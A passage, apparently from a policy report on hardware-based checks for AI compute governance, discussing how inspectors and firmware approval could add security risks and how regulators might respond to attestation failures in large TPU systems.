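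The checks can also weaken security. Every inspector, meter and network device gives attackers another possible way in. An outside body that has to approve firmware could delay a critical fix, or a government could use that body to disable a company's chips. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

Failed checks could be expensive too. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong attestation result can condemn hardware worth millions, and that supercomputers with thousands of TPUs need almost every component to be working. A regulator that shut down a whole system after each unexplained failure would mostly be responding to software bugs. The regulator could instead isolate the affected machine, repeat the test and extend the investigation only if the failure persisted or appeared elsewhere.
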